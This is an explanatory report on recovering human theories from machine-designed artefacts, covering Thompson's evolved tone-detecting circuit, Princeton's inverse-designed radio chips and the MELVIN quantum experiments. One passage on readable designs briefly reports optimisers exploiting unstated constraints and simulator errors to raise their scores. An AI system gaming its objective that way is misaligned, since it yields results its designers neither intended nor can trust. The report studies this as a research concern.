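# Recovering human-understandable theories from machine-generated artefacts and designs

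## What it means to recover a theory from something a machine made

Engineers can build a battery from a new material, measure how much energy it stores and sell it before anyone knows why the material performs so well. A theory of the material is a separate achievement, which would let chemists predict which changes to the compound would ruin the effect and which other compounds would show it. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) give this example in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, arguing that even discovering the best storage material ever known would not amount to understanding unless chemists could use the principles behind it in other settings.

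Computer programs now produce many things that work but that nobody can yet explain, including electronic circuits, designs for physics experiments, ways of playing chess, models of proteins and genomes, and mathematical proofs. These are all *artefacts*, meaning things produced by a machine that people can study apart from the machine. The *maker* is the system that produced the artefact. It may be a search program, a trained neural network (a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training rather than from written rules) or a language model (a neural network trained on text). *Recovery* means using an artefact to reconstruct a theory that people can state, check and apply to new problems.

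### Chiang's interpreters

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang imagined a profession devoted to recovery in *Catching Crumbs from the Table*, a one-page story published in *Nature* in June 2000. The story is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. Genetically altered people, called metahumans, do all the frontier science and share their findings through a neural link that ordinary brains cannot use. The remaining human scientists practise hermeneutics, the interpretation of difficult texts.

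Some scientists study human translations of metahuman publications. There are terabytes of these translations, which are cryptic but presumably not entirely inaccurate, and experiments recently confirmed one decipherment of ten-year-old papers on the genetics of tissue compatibility. Other scientists study metahuman appliances, mostly by crystallography, and learn from them about mechanosynthesis, the building of materials by placing molecules mechanically. The texts contain claims that translation may have garbled, while the appliances contain no claims but perform in ways that any proposed explanation has to fit.

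Chiang's scientists take the devices apart to learn the physical principles, not to manufacture a rival product, so a perfect copy of an appliance would not help them. People in the story also use a metahuman device without understanding it. They study a metahuman particle collider under the Gobi desert with a portable neutrino detector, a metahuman device whose operating principles "remain elusive".

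Critics within the story call this work a waste of time, like research into bronze smelting by people who can already get steel tools from Europe. The editorial replies that the comparison might hold if humans were competing with metahumans, but that they are not. It adds that interpretation contributes to human knowledge as original research did, and that human researchers may notice applications the metahumans overlooked. The point about competition depends on the economy of abundance that Chiang stipulates. The point about applications applies more easily to the real world, since someone who understands a principle can use it for purposes its discoverer never had. *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (2025) takes up a real version of the dispute, conceding that accurate prediction without insight might satisfy an engineer but insisting that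 basic science should keep human understanding as a goal.

The physicist Mario Krenn, whose group writes programs that design physics experiments, and the philosopher Heather Champion think the world of the story is close. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (2026), they argue that a machine design which beats the best human one must contain ideas people can learn from. That seems too strong, because a design might win through many small adjustments with no statable idea behind them. Krenn and Champion also allow that a system with more memory and speed than people have could arrive at models beyond human capacity.

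### Understanding as an ability

Whether anyone has recovered a theory depends on what counts as understanding one. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel thought understanding was a psychological by-product of research, not something philosophers needed to study. The physicist Lord Kelvin judged whether he understood a thing by whether he could make a mechanical model of it, while Erwin Schrödinger, also a physicist, wanted to be able to visualise it. In *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks (2003) proposed a general criterion that allows for such differences. They treat models and pictures as tools that help some scientists and not others, and argue that understanding lies in what scientists can do with a theory.

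In de Regt's later version, from his 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if they have an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory, agrees with the evidence and does not contradict itself. A theory is intelligible to them if it has qualities that help them use it. One way to tell, according to de Regt, is whether they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without doing the exact calculation. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as a collection of moving molecules can see that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often.

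The philosophers Boge and de Regt point out in *Machine Learning Discoveries and Scientific Understanding in Particle Physics* that a theory that passes the test is intelligible, but one that fails may still be intelligible in some other way, and that the test suits mathematical theories best. Intelligibility also depends on people's skills and background knowledge. A theory can be clear to a dozen specialists and no one else, and it can become clear to a later generation. A claim that people understand an artefact is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which people.

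*Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron, de Regt and colleagues, 2024) treats understanding as a matter of degree and proposes to measure it with questions. The easiest questions are about what is the case, such as what the charge of the electron is. Harder ones are about why something is the case, such as why charge is conserved. The hardest are about what would happen if something were different, such as how the swing of a weight on a spring would change if the spring were stiffer, or what would follow if the spring broke. Barman and colleagues reject the objection that real understanding requires a particular inner state or mechanism, arguing that examiners judge students only by their answers. They also deny that a theory must be literally true to give understanding, since much of science relies on idealised models. A recovered theory can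 therefore give understanding even if it simplifies the artefact a good deal.

De Regt's account concerns theories and phenomena, but many machine-made artefacts are devices. *Technological Understanding* (De Jong and De Haro, 2026) extends the account to devices. In their view, a device is intelligible to a person who can recognise the characteristic consequences of operating it without operating it. An MRI scanner is intelligible to a radiologist who can foresee how a change in its magnetic fields or radio pulses will alter the image, but not to most patients. Technological understanding aims at getting something done, while scientific understanding aims at explaining why something happens, and a person can have a lot of one with little of the other.

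De Jong and De Haro also hold that every technology exploits a phenomenon that someone has at some point explained. Artefacts found by automatic search are hard to reconcile with that claim. A search program must score its candidates, either in simulation or on real hardware. If it uses a simulator, known theory has gone into the simulator, but nobody need have explained the particular effect that makes the winning candidate win. If it uses real hardware, it doesn't need even the theory built into a simulator.

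### Three roles for a computer

Krenn and colleagues asked dozens of scientists how computers had helped them find new ideas, and sorted the answers, along with examples from the literature, into three roles. One role is as a microscope, revealing things that experiments cannot reach. For instance, simulations of the coronavirus spike protein showed that the sugar molecules attached to it have biological functions that differ between the protein's open and closed shapes. This finding changed how researchers thought about such sugars in general.

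A computer can also inspire people by producing a surprising result, which they then explain with a general concept. In a study of ammonia under high pressure, a computation found an unexpected stable crystal made of alternating layers of NH<sub>2</sub> and NH<sub>4</sub> instead of densely packed NH<sub>3</sub>. The researchers recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, in which one molecule passes a proton to another, as in acid-base chemistry. Chemists can now apply that idea to other matter under pressure without running a simulation. Most people who attempt to recover a theory hope for this kind of result.

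In the last role, the computer is itself an agent of understanding, which generalises from its results and applies the ideas to new phenomena. In 2022, Krenn and colleagues found no example of this in the literature or among the scientists they asked. By their criteria, a machine has gained scientific understanding if it can recognise the characteristic consequences of a theory without exact computation and use them in a new context, or if it can transfer its understanding to a human expert.

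Both conditions are hard to apply. A program does little besides compute, so "without exact computation" is an odd requirement for one, and the condition about transfer assumes the understanding it is supposed to test for. Krenn and colleagues therefore devised a test with three participants. A teacher, human or machine, explains a theory and its qualitative consequences to a human student. A human referee then examines the teacher and student separately. If the referee cannot distinguish the quality of their non-trivial explanations across a range of contexts, the teacher counts as having understanding.

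Barman and colleagues found three faults in this test. A teacher who understands the material will fail if the student is a poor learner, and a teacher and student who are equally wrong will pass. The result also depends so heavily on the choice of referee and contexts that different referees could reach different verdicts. Barman and colleagues propose examining the student before and after the lessons, with different questions on the same material, and examining the teacher separately. This design is more useful for recovery because it measures what the human gained and leaves open whether the machine understood anything. It still takes human students and time, and Krenn and Champion concede that their own test does not scale up for a similar reason.

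Researchers disagree about whether a machine's understanding can always be transferred to people. Krenn and colleagues believed in 2022 that it should be, however far it went beyond that of human experts. Boge and de Regt are less sure, because theories consist of concepts and people may be unable to use a network's concepts. They cite an experiment by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who built a set of training images in which the only useful patterns left were ones that a little noise can destroy. A network trained on these images still did very well on ordinary ones. So patterns that a person would not pick out as properties of anything can be predictive. By 2026 Krenn had moved some way towards Boge and de Regt's position, writing with Champion that it is uncertain whether people will ever fully understand solutions as a superhuman system would.

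### Four places to look

People who want the theory behind an artefact can search for it in four places, and the natural place to start is the artefact itself. How much they can learn from it depends heavily on its form, since a person can read a formula or a labelled diagram but not a table of a million numbers. For this reason, Krenn and colleagues recommend that programs deliver their solutions in an interpretable form, and Krenn's own programs draw quantum experiments as graphs.

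If the maker is a trained network, some of what it learned may be visible in its internals. Boge and de Regt describe a network that Raban Iten and colleagues trained to predict where the planets and the sun appear from Earth. The network had to pass its information through a layer of only a few units, and those units came to encode angles measured from the sun, although nobody had built in the fact that planets orbit the sun. Microscope AI, a proposal for learning from advanced systems, would make studying a model's internals the whole point of training it.

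The difficulty is recognising what one has found. In another of Boge and de Regt's cases, Spencer Chang and colleagues had a network that could detect signs of a hypothetical new particle in simulated collision data. They suspected that it relied on invariant mass, a quantity physicists calculate from energies and momenta to identify particles, so they removed the information in the mass distribution by reweighting the data until it was flat. The network's performance collapsed, which is good evidence that it had learned something equivalent to mass by itself. But Chang and colleagues knew what to flatten because they already had the concept of mass, and Boge and de Regt doubt that anyone without it would have noticed what was missing.

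Another source is the machine's own explanation. A plain search program can't give one, but a language model can write pages, which puts its readers in the position of Chiang's textual scholars, since the account may be right, garbled, or fluent but irrelevant. Krenn and Champion still consider this a promising route, because people learn from one another by talking, not by inspecting neural circuits. They want a "Teacher AI" that would explain solutions (its own or another system's), draw diagrams, run the simulators physicists use, and set exercises to check that the student has understood.

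Finally, people can compare a family of related artefacts to find what they share. In *Science as Hermeneutics*, a 4gravitons blog post prompted by Chiang's story, a theoretical physicist describes doing this by hand. His field calculates scattering amplitudes, which are formulas for the probabilities of particle collisions. The standard method, Feynman diagrams, is reliable but slow, so researchers use it to calculate many formulas, then compare them for patterns that would give a shortcut. They can prove some of these patterns, and they provisionally assume that others they have seen repeatedly will continue. Comparison helps separate what matters from the accidents of a single specimen, though a pattern can also reflect how the specimens were chosen.

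### Four questions for every case

A circuit and a proof have little in common as objects, but the same four questions apply to both:

1. Does it work, and how do people know?
2. Can people say how this one works?
3. Can they state a general principle?
4. Have they used the principle to make or prove something the machine did not?

What counts as working depends on the artefact. A circuit has to perform on the bench, a strategy has to win games, a predictive model has to be right about data it has not seen, and a proof has to have no logical gaps. The strength of the evidence also varies, since a device that works in simulation may fail when built. None of these checks requires an explanation of why the artefact works. Krenn and Champion verify their machine-made designs with tools independent of the program that found them, and some designs for gravitational-wave detectors passed that check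 but remained unexplained after half a year of attempts to understand them.

Explaining how one artefact works means tracing its performance back to its parts. The what-if questions of Barman and colleagues are a fair test of such an explanation, because someone who has traced a circuit should be able to predict what happens when a given component is removed. But someone can explain one artefact this way and learn nothing about any other. A general principle covers cases nobody has examined yet, as the idea of spontaneous ionisation applies beyond ammonia.

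This report asks about use because principles are easy to invent after the fact. An explanation may fit one artefact by luck, or because the people who wrote it knew the answer they wanted. Krenn and colleagues make a related complaint about programs that "rediscover" known laws of physics. The programmers know the law in advance, and may build it into the code or the choice of variables without noticing. A new device or theorem that people reach by using the principle is much harder to attribute to luck or hindsight. A "no" is weaker evidence than a "yes", because the artefact may be only a few weeks old, or nobody may have tried to use the principle.

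## Circuits designed by evolution and by neural networks

In the mid-1990s, Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, had a computer program design an electronic circuit by imitating natural selection. The program tested every candidate on a real chip instead of in a simulator. Thompson (1996) described the resulting circuit in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*. It worked almost perfectly, but he could only partly explain it.

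### Thompson's tone detector

The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small components, called cells, that software can rewire. Each cell connects to its four neighbours and can perform any logical operation on two inputs, such as outputting 1 only when both inputs are 1. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the chip's 64 × 64 cells. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 per cell, specified each circuit.

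The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This would be trivial with a clock to time the waves against, but Thompson provided no clock and no components outside the chip, and many people thought the task impossible. A cell passes on a signal in less than five nanoseconds, while one cycle of the 1 kHz tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long.

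The program started with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the chip, played the resulting circuit five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and recorded the output voltage, summed over each burst. It then calculated a score, known as the fitness:

F = |k<sub>1</sub>A − k<sub>2</sub>B| / 10

Here A is the total of the five readings for the 1 kHz tone, B is the total for the 10 kHz tone, and k<sub>1</sub> and k<sub>2</sub> are constants. A circuit scored well if its average output differed greatly between the tones, in either direction. The two constants differ by less than 1%, but when Thompson set both to 1, slight measurement effects raised the scores of useless circuits that just passed the input through, and the search could not get past them.

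To form the next generation, the program copied the best string unchanged and bred 49 others. It chose parents by rank, so that the best string had, on average, twice as many offspring as the middle one. It combined parts of two parents with a probability of 0.7, and flipped an average of 2.7 bits in each new string. For this to work, small improvements had to raise the score slightly. Earlier experiments, which checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1, had failed.

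The best of the first 50 circuits put out a constant 5 volts regardless of its input. By generation 220 the best circuit was more or less copying its input, and by generation 1,400 its output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. Thompson wrote that the waveforms at generation 2,550 "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and he stopped the run at generation 5,000, after two to three weeks. The final circuit switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts with no visible delay. It also gave steady outputs for tones outside its training, 5 volts above about 4.5 kHz and 0 volts below about 1.6 kHz.

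To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson wrote a program that picked cells at random and fixed their outputs at 0 or 1, leaving each one fixed if performance did not suffer. The circuit needed only 32 cells. He thought a human designer would need considerably more silicon for the same job, though he admitted that a genius might prove him wrong.

Some of the 32 cells had no connection through which they could affect the output. Holding one of these cells in the top-left corner at a constant value caused only small faults, such as a stray pulse or a short delay, but doing the same to another severely disrupted the circuit, even though the result of that cell's logical operation was not passed to any other cell. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

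The circuit's performance also depended on its location. When Thompson loaded the final population onto a different corner of the same chip, the best string lost about 7% of its score. Another string in the population came within 0.1% of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit also performed worse on another chip of the same model. Thompson then warmed the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, and each change shifted the frequencies that the circuit could separate. It worked perfectly only across the ten-degree range in which it had evolved. The circuit had no clock, so its timing depended entirely on the physical behaviour of its components, which varies with temperature.

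### Thompson and Layzell's analysis

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later tried to work out how the circuit told the tones apart. Engineers usually explain a circuit by dividing it into parts and saying what each part does, but the fitness score had not rewarded designs with separate parts. They therefore borrowed methods from neuroscience as well as electronics. Holding cells constant one at a time, for instance, resembles studying a brain by damaging parts of it. Researchers have since tried that approach on a microprocessor whose workings they already knew.

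Thompson and Layzell began by drawing the circuit as if every cell were an ordinary logic gate. The drawing could not fully describe the circuit, because it contained loops in which a gate's output fed back into its own input with no clock to control the timing. Gates in such loops may not have time to settle at 0 or 1, so digital designers forbid them. But the drawing showed that a high input blocked most of the loops, much as an AND gate with one input at 0 gives 0 whatever its other input does. Thompson and Layzell divided the circuit into parts A, B and C. Within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, A and B stopped changing and stayed static until the input fell. C, which supplied the output, held its previous value.

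They then tried single pulses instead of continuous tones. The output changed only after a pulse ended, and within 200 nanoseconds it settled at a level that depended on the pulse's length. The circuit therefore distinguished 0.5-millisecond pulses from 0.05-millisecond pulses, although all its gates were static during the pulse.

Thompson and Layzell found this hard to believe and checked it in several ways. The chip's power consumption dropped to its resting level during a pulse. They routed internal signals to an external pin and saw no activity, though the probing sometimes changed or destroyed the circuit's behaviour. They also built a small detector on the chip for signals too brief to see from outside, and it detected none.

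A computer simulation never reproduced the circuit's behaviour, even when researchers varied the time delays and stray capacitances (unintended stores of electric charge) over a wide range. A copy built from separate small chips did not work either. These failures suggested that the circuit relied on some property of the FPGA that both the simulation and the copy lacked.

Thompson and Layzell found a better clue by going back through the program's records to the first ancestor that had responded to frequency at all. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor always oscillated at the lower rate, yet the two had identical logic diagrams. They differed only in details such as the source of an input that a cell did not use.

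Part A of the final circuit oscillated in a similar way. The length of the pulse determined the state in which A started to oscillate, and B and C used the first 100 nanoseconds of that oscillation to produce a steady output. Thompson and Layzell understood this stage well enough to simulate it. They could also explain the grey cells, which all lay on or next to the paths from A to B and C. Interfering with these cells changed how long signals took to travel, and changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect.

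The researchers never identified the physical effect that recorded the length of the pulse. They ruled out continuing activity in the gates, heating, and metastability, in which a gate hovers between 0 and 1. They guessed that a stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse, but could not confirm it. They could explain most of this circuit, but had no timing principle to apply to another one.

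The partial explanation was still useful. Some circuits run normally for a long time and then suddenly misbehave, which a test lasting a few seconds would not reveal. Thompson and Layzell did not know how the timing worked, but they could conclude that such failures were very unlikely because every high input returned the gates to the same static state.

Other evolved circuits were also hard to explain. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) describes a 2002 paper in which Layzell and a colleague, Jon Bird, reported trouble understanding how their evolved oscillators worked. But evolution sometimes produces familiar designs. Jason Lohn, who evolved hardware at NASA, told Salon that several programs had arrived at designs other inventors had already patented.

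### Radio chips designed at Princeton

Engineers at Princeton University have also produced circuits that they cannot explain, but in their case the physics is well known. Radio-frequency chips, which send and receive wireless signals, contain shaped pieces of metal that carry signals between transistors and antennas. Engineers normally choose a familiar shape and adjust its dimensions. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (Karahan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes inverse design, in which the engineers stated the performance they wanted and a program searched for a shape that delivers it. They specified this performance as scattering parameters, which describe, at each frequency, how much of a signal entering one connection is reflected and how much comes out of another.

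Simulating the electromagnetic field around every candidate would take far too long, so the group trained a neural network to predict the simulator's results. Karahan, Shao and Sengupta explain the method for antennas in *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*. They divide a surface into 12 × 12 squares, each with or without metal, which gives 2<sup>144</sup> possible patterns, or about 2 × 10<sup>43</sup>. For any pattern, the network predicts three scattering parameters at 81 frequencies between 20 and 40 GHz. They trained it first on 300,000 quick simulations, then on 128,000 more accurate ones.

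An evolutionary search like Thompson's then breeds patterns in populations of about 4,000. The network evaluates a population in less than a second, and 100 generations take about two minutes. Such a search evaluates roughly 400,000 patterns, about as many as the group simulated to train the network. The large savings in simulation therefore come from using the same network for many designs, as Karahan and colleagues acknowledge.

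In an earlier study, *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (Karahan, Liu and Sengupta, 2023), the group measured an amplifier containing one of these metal structures. The amplifier worked from 30 to 94 GHz, an unusually wide range, with a maximum output of about 47 to 89 milliwatts. Its power-added efficiency, the share of the supplied power that it added to the signal, was between 16% and 24.7%. The group also fabricated some of the 2024 designs. According to a summary of the 2024 study, *Researchers used deep learning and an evolutionary algorithm to design chips*, the fabricated designs performed much as the network had predicted, and designing a chip 300 micrometres square took about six minutes, compared with 21 days by traditional methods.

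Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones* reports that the prototype chips beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. The trade magazine Electronics For You makes the more modest claim that the layouts matched, and sometimes outperformed, those of experienced engineers.

Kaushik Sengupta, who leads the group, compared one amplifier's layout to "an arbitrary pattern or perhaps a QR code" in an article that Boing Boing quotes. He also said that people cannot really understand the structures, a remark that Live Science used as the title of *Humans cannot really understand them*. Many of the program's designs did not work, and Sengupta said human designers were still needed to correct its mistakes.

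Engineers know the equations that govern the metal in these chips, and they can calculate what would happen if they removed any one square. Sengupta's remark therefore does not mean that the chips rely on an unknown effect, as Thompson's circuit did. But the chips fail de Regt's test of intelligibility, because engineers cannot look at a pattern and foresee roughly what it will do without doing the calculation.

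Attempts to extract design rules from these layouts are hard to find. Recent work mostly applies automatic search to more kinds of component. Gruet (2026), in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*, describes a method from the University of Southern California for finding radio chips beyond the reach of traditional engineering. Live Science's *Beyond human intuition* reports on parts for chips that process light, including mirrors 11 micrometres long that reflect up to 98.5% of the light. Once engineers have trained a network, they could look for rules by generating many layouts for the same specification in a few minutes and comparing the successful ones for shared features.

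### Constraints that would make designs readable

An optimiser favours anything that improves its score, whether or not the engineers thought of it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising solutions from across machine learning, some of which broke constraints that the researchers had assumed but never specified. Digital designers assume that gates output only 0 or 1 and that unconnected cells do not affect each other. These assumptions hold only if engineers follow certain rules, which Thompson's program did not have to follow.

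A search that uses a simulator cannot exploit physical effects that the simulator leaves out, but it can exploit the simulator's errors. The same is true when a neural network replaces the simulator. The search will favour patterns whose performance the network overestimates, which may be one reason many of the Princeton designs failed.

Engineers keep their own circuits understandable by dividing them into parts, limiting how the parts interact, and using a clock to control when signals change. They could require a search program to do the same. The search would then cover fewer designs, and conventional methods of analysis would work on the results. But these restrictions would rule out Thompson's 32-cell circuit. They might also slow the search, because a neatly divided design may be harder to improve through small changes.

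Making a circuit more robust would not necessarily make it readable. Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. This would discourage circuits that depended on the quirks of one chip, but a circuit could still use an unexplained effect common to all ten. The designers of the light-processing parts limited how sharply the shapes could curve so that the parts could be manufactured, but the search still often produced structures "no human would have drawn", as one of the researchers said in a statement quoted by Live Science.

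Engineers can also restrict the unreadable part of a design to one component. *Deep Learning-Driven Black-Box Doherty Power Amplifier with Pixelated Output Combiner* (2026) does this with the Doherty amplifier, a well-known design in which a second amplifier assists the main one when the signal is strong. A neural network and an evolutionary search design only the combiner, the metal structure that joins the two outputs. An engineer can explain what the combiner has to do and how the amplifier uses it, but not why its pattern of squares works. However, the search cannot discover a better alternative to the Doherty arrangement. SciTechDaily reports that Sengupta's group plans to link several structures and eventually design entire wireless chips, which would make its designs less readable.

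How much performance engineers would give up for a readable design probably depends on the component. Karahan, Liu and Sengupta argue that there is no reason to expect familiar shapes to be close to the best possible. But if Electronics For You is right that some of the Princeton layouts only matched the work of experienced engineers, a conventional layout would have performed just as well in those cases, though it would have taken longer to design.

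## Quantum optics experiments found by search programs

Physicists have learned more from machine-designed experiments with light than engineers have from machine-designed radio chips. The best-documented case began at the University of Vienna, where Mario Krenn, then a doctoral student, wrote a search program called MELVIN. One of its designs looked impossible, and by working out why it was possible, Krenn and his colleagues found a general method they could use without the program.

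### Entangled photons

Physicists can encode information in several properties of photons, the particles of light. One is polarisation, which has two basic values, horizontal and vertical. Another is orbital angular momentum, which depends on the spatial shape of the light beam and has many possible values. Physicists number these values 0, 1, 2 and so on, and call them modes. A photon can be in a superposition (a combination) of several modes, but measuring its mode gives only one of them.

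Photons are entangled if nobody can fully describe their joint state by describing each photon separately. An example is the GHZ state, named after the physicists Daniel Greenberger, Michael Horne and Anton Zeilinger. For three photons, it looks like this:

|000⟩ + |111⟩

If a measurement finds one photon in mode 0, the others will be in mode 0 too, and the same is true of mode 1. The plus sign means the two possibilities, or terms, are in superposition, so they can reinforce or cancel other terms as waves do. This state is two-dimensional because each photon has two possible modes, and adding |222⟩ would make it three-dimensional.

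Laboratories create such states with a few standard components. A laser shines into a nonlinear crystal, which occasionally emits a pair of photons. Beam splitters put a photon in a superposition of two paths, holograms change its orbital angular momentum, and phase shifters delay it by a fraction of a wavelength. Researchers usually count only the runs in which every detector registers one photon at the same time.

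### How MELVIN searched

In late 2013, Krenn and his colleagues spent weeks trying to design an experiment that would produce a three-dimensional GHZ state of three photons. According to Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived*, every design failed. Krenn wrote a program to calculate what a given arrangement of components would produce, then extended it to assemble arrangements itself. Within a few hours, it found a design that three experimentalists and a theorist had sought for months.

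*Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that placed components at random on six light paths, which allowed about 10<sup>15</sup> arrangements, and used algebra to calculate the resulting state. If the state met the researchers' criteria, the program simplified the arrangement and reported it. In roughly 150 hours on a notebook computer, it found 51 experiments, each producing a different kind of entanglement.

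MELVIN could also store a successful arrangement as a component for later designs. The group tested this on a different task, which was to find arrangements that move photons through a repeating cycle of modes. Without the stored components, the program found no three-step or eight-step cycles in 250 hours. With them, it found a three-step cycle in an average of 90 minutes and an eight-step one in three and a half hours.

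The designs were unfamiliar and often lopsided, but the researchers could explain some of their common features. In 50 of the 51 experiments, one of the four paths from the crystals never mixed with any other path. Keeping it separate lets the researchers discard unwanted runs in which one crystal emits two pairs and the other emits none, because at least one detector then registers nothing. Some designs used beam splitters only to dim a beam, because Krenn had not given the program any filters.

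### A ten-dimensional state

Krenn described the impossible-looking design in an account he wrote for Dharna and colleagues. He had given the program two crystals, each able to emit a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions. Three modes for each pair make nine combinations, so he assumed that nine dimensions was the upper limit. When he checked the program after a week, it had found a state with ten. He told Scientific American that his first thought was "My program has a bug because the solution cannot exist". Krenn dates the run to March 2014, whereas the magazine describes him puzzling over the printouts in a Vienna café in early 2016.

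Four photons can come from one pair in each crystal, two pairs in crystal 1, or two pairs in crystal 2. Krenn had assumed that each crystal would emit one pair, but this design put all three possibilities in superposition. Most of MELVIN's designs got rid of double emissions, but this one used them to obtain extra dimensions.

After several days of discussion with his supervisor, Zeilinger, Krenn realised that the program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s. In 1991, Xin Yu Zou, Li Jun Wang and Leonard Mandel at the University of Rochester aligned two crystals so that one photon from either crystal would leave along the same path. Detecting that photon did not reveal which crystal it came from, and its partner was in a superposition of two paths.

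Zeilinger's own group overlapped the paths of both photons in 1994. In such an experiment, each crystal alone might produce 1,000 pairs per second. Adjusting a phase shifter between the crystals can raise the combined rate to 4,000, because the two waves add to twice the amplitude and the rate is proportional to the amplitude squared. Other settings can reduce the rate to zero. Krenn had not known about Mandel's technique. The subtitle of a later review, *Quantum Indistinguishability by Path Identity* (2021), calls the subject a "sleeping beauty", a term for research neglected for years before its importance is recognised.

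The group recognised the technique but did not immediately see a general principle. MELVIN had placed the crystals inside an interferometer, a device that splits a light path and recombines it, and this obscured what the crystals were doing. *Entanglement by Path Identity* (Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues, 2016) describes how the group isolated the idea by restricting the program. They first allowed it to use several crystals in superposition with overlapping paths, but removed the beam splitters and everything else that could make the photons interact. It still found high-dimensional entangled states, using only crystals and components that shift a photon's mode. They then limited it to two-dimensional polarisation, and it found a solution simple enough for them to see the basic idea.

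Thompson and Layzell analysed their tone detector by disabling parts of the finished circuit. Krenn's group instead reran the search with fewer components, which showed that overlapping paths could produce entanglement without the rest of the original design.

The group called the method entanglement by path identity. It starts with photon pairs that have no entanglement within or between them. The experimenter puts pairs from different crystals in superposition and aligns their paths so that nothing reveals which crystals emitted them. The usual method for four photons starts with two entangled pairs and uses a beam splitter to erase the information about which crystal each photon came from, whereas with path identity that information never exists. The researchers also realised that a common source of entangled pairs, made of two crystals placed one behind the other, was the simplest case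 of their method.

### Turning experiments into graphs

The group then counted the ways to combine more crystals and found 1, 1, 6 and 6,240 for one, two, three and four photon-pair sources. Krenn looked up these numbers in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences and found that they matched a sequence from graph theory.

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, joined by lines, called edges. A perfect matching is a selection of edges that touches every vertex exactly once. In a complete graph, every vertex has an edge to every other. The sequence gives the number of ways to divide all the edges of a complete graph into perfect matchings.

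In *Quantum Experiments and Graphs*, Krenn, Gu and Zeilinger (2017) used this coincidence to translate experiments into graphs. Each photon path becomes a vertex, and each crystal becomes an edge between the two paths it sends photons along. A run in which every detector registers one photon corresponds to a perfect matching.

One example setup has four detectors, a, b, c and d, and six crystals, each named after the two detectors it sends photons to. Holograms put the photons from ab and cd in mode 0, those from ac and bd in mode 1, and those from ad and bc in mode 2. The laser is weak enough that more than two pairs almost never appear at once. Two pairs can arise in 21 ways, including those in which one crystal produces both pairs. The table shows five of them.

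| Crystals that fire | Photons at a, b, c, d | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ab and cd | 1, 1, 1, 1 | \|0000⟩ |
| ac and bd | 1, 1, 1, 1 | \|1111⟩ |
| ad and bc | 1, 1, 1, 1 | \|2222⟩ |
| ab and ac | 2, 1, 1, 0 | discarded |
| ab twice | 2, 2, 0, 0 | discarded |

The other 16 ways also leave at least one detector without a photon. The three that remain are the perfect matchings of the graph, and together they give |0000⟩ + |1111⟩ + |2222⟩, a three-dimensional GHZ state of four photons. Someone who knows the translation can see this from a drawing of the graph, without calculating the quantum state. But the translation does not make every calculation easy, because there is no known efficient way to count the perfect matchings of large graphs.

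### What the graphs rule out

The translation soon exposed a mistake in a 2016 claim by Krenn and colleagues that adding crystals would extend the four-photon design to GHZ states of n photons in n − 1 dimensions, for any even n. A graph for six photons, with three layers of three crystals, has a fourth perfect matching that takes one edge from each layer. This matching adds what the researchers called a Maverick term, in which the photons are in different modes, such as |121200⟩, so the result is not a GHZ state.

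Krenn and colleagues then proved which GHZ states this kind of experiment can produce, using an argument that I. Bogdanov had posted on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians. A GHZ state requires a graph whose perfect matchings have no edges in common. Suppose one matching is green and another red. Together they form closed loops in which the colours alternate. If there are two or more loops, taking the green edges from one and the red edges from the others gives a mixed matching, which is a Maverick term. The two matchings must therefore form a single loop through every vertex. Such a loop can be any size, so two-dimensional GHZ states can have any even number of photons.

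A third dimension requires a blue matching. If a blue edge divides the rest of the loop into two even-sized parts, green and red edges can pair off the vertices in both parts, giving another Maverick term. If every blue edge leaves two odd-sized parts, two blue edges must start at neighbouring vertices and cross. These two edges also form a mixed matching with edges from the loop, unless there are only four vertices, which the two blue edges already cover. Three dimensions are therefore possible with four photons, but not with more.

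This proof assumes that unwanted terms cannot cancel, but in a real experiment they can if the experimenter adjusts the phases. To allow for this, physicists give each edge a weight, a complex number that represents the strength and phase of the source. They multiply the weights in each perfect matching, then add the results for matchings that give the same term. An unwanted term disappears if its total is zero.

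Krenn and the physicist Xuemei Gu conjectured that even with cancellation, no perfect GHZ state of more than four photons can have more than two dimensions in this kind of experiment. They offered cash rewards for a solution, but the conjecture was still open as of October 2026, according to *Connectivity Bounds for GHZ Graphs* (Chandran and Gajjala, 2026). Mathematicians have proved it for graphs that can be disconnected by removing at most two vertices. If both photons from each source must have the same mode, a computer-assisted proof rules out three dimensions for six photons. For eight photons, it rules out four dimensions but not three.

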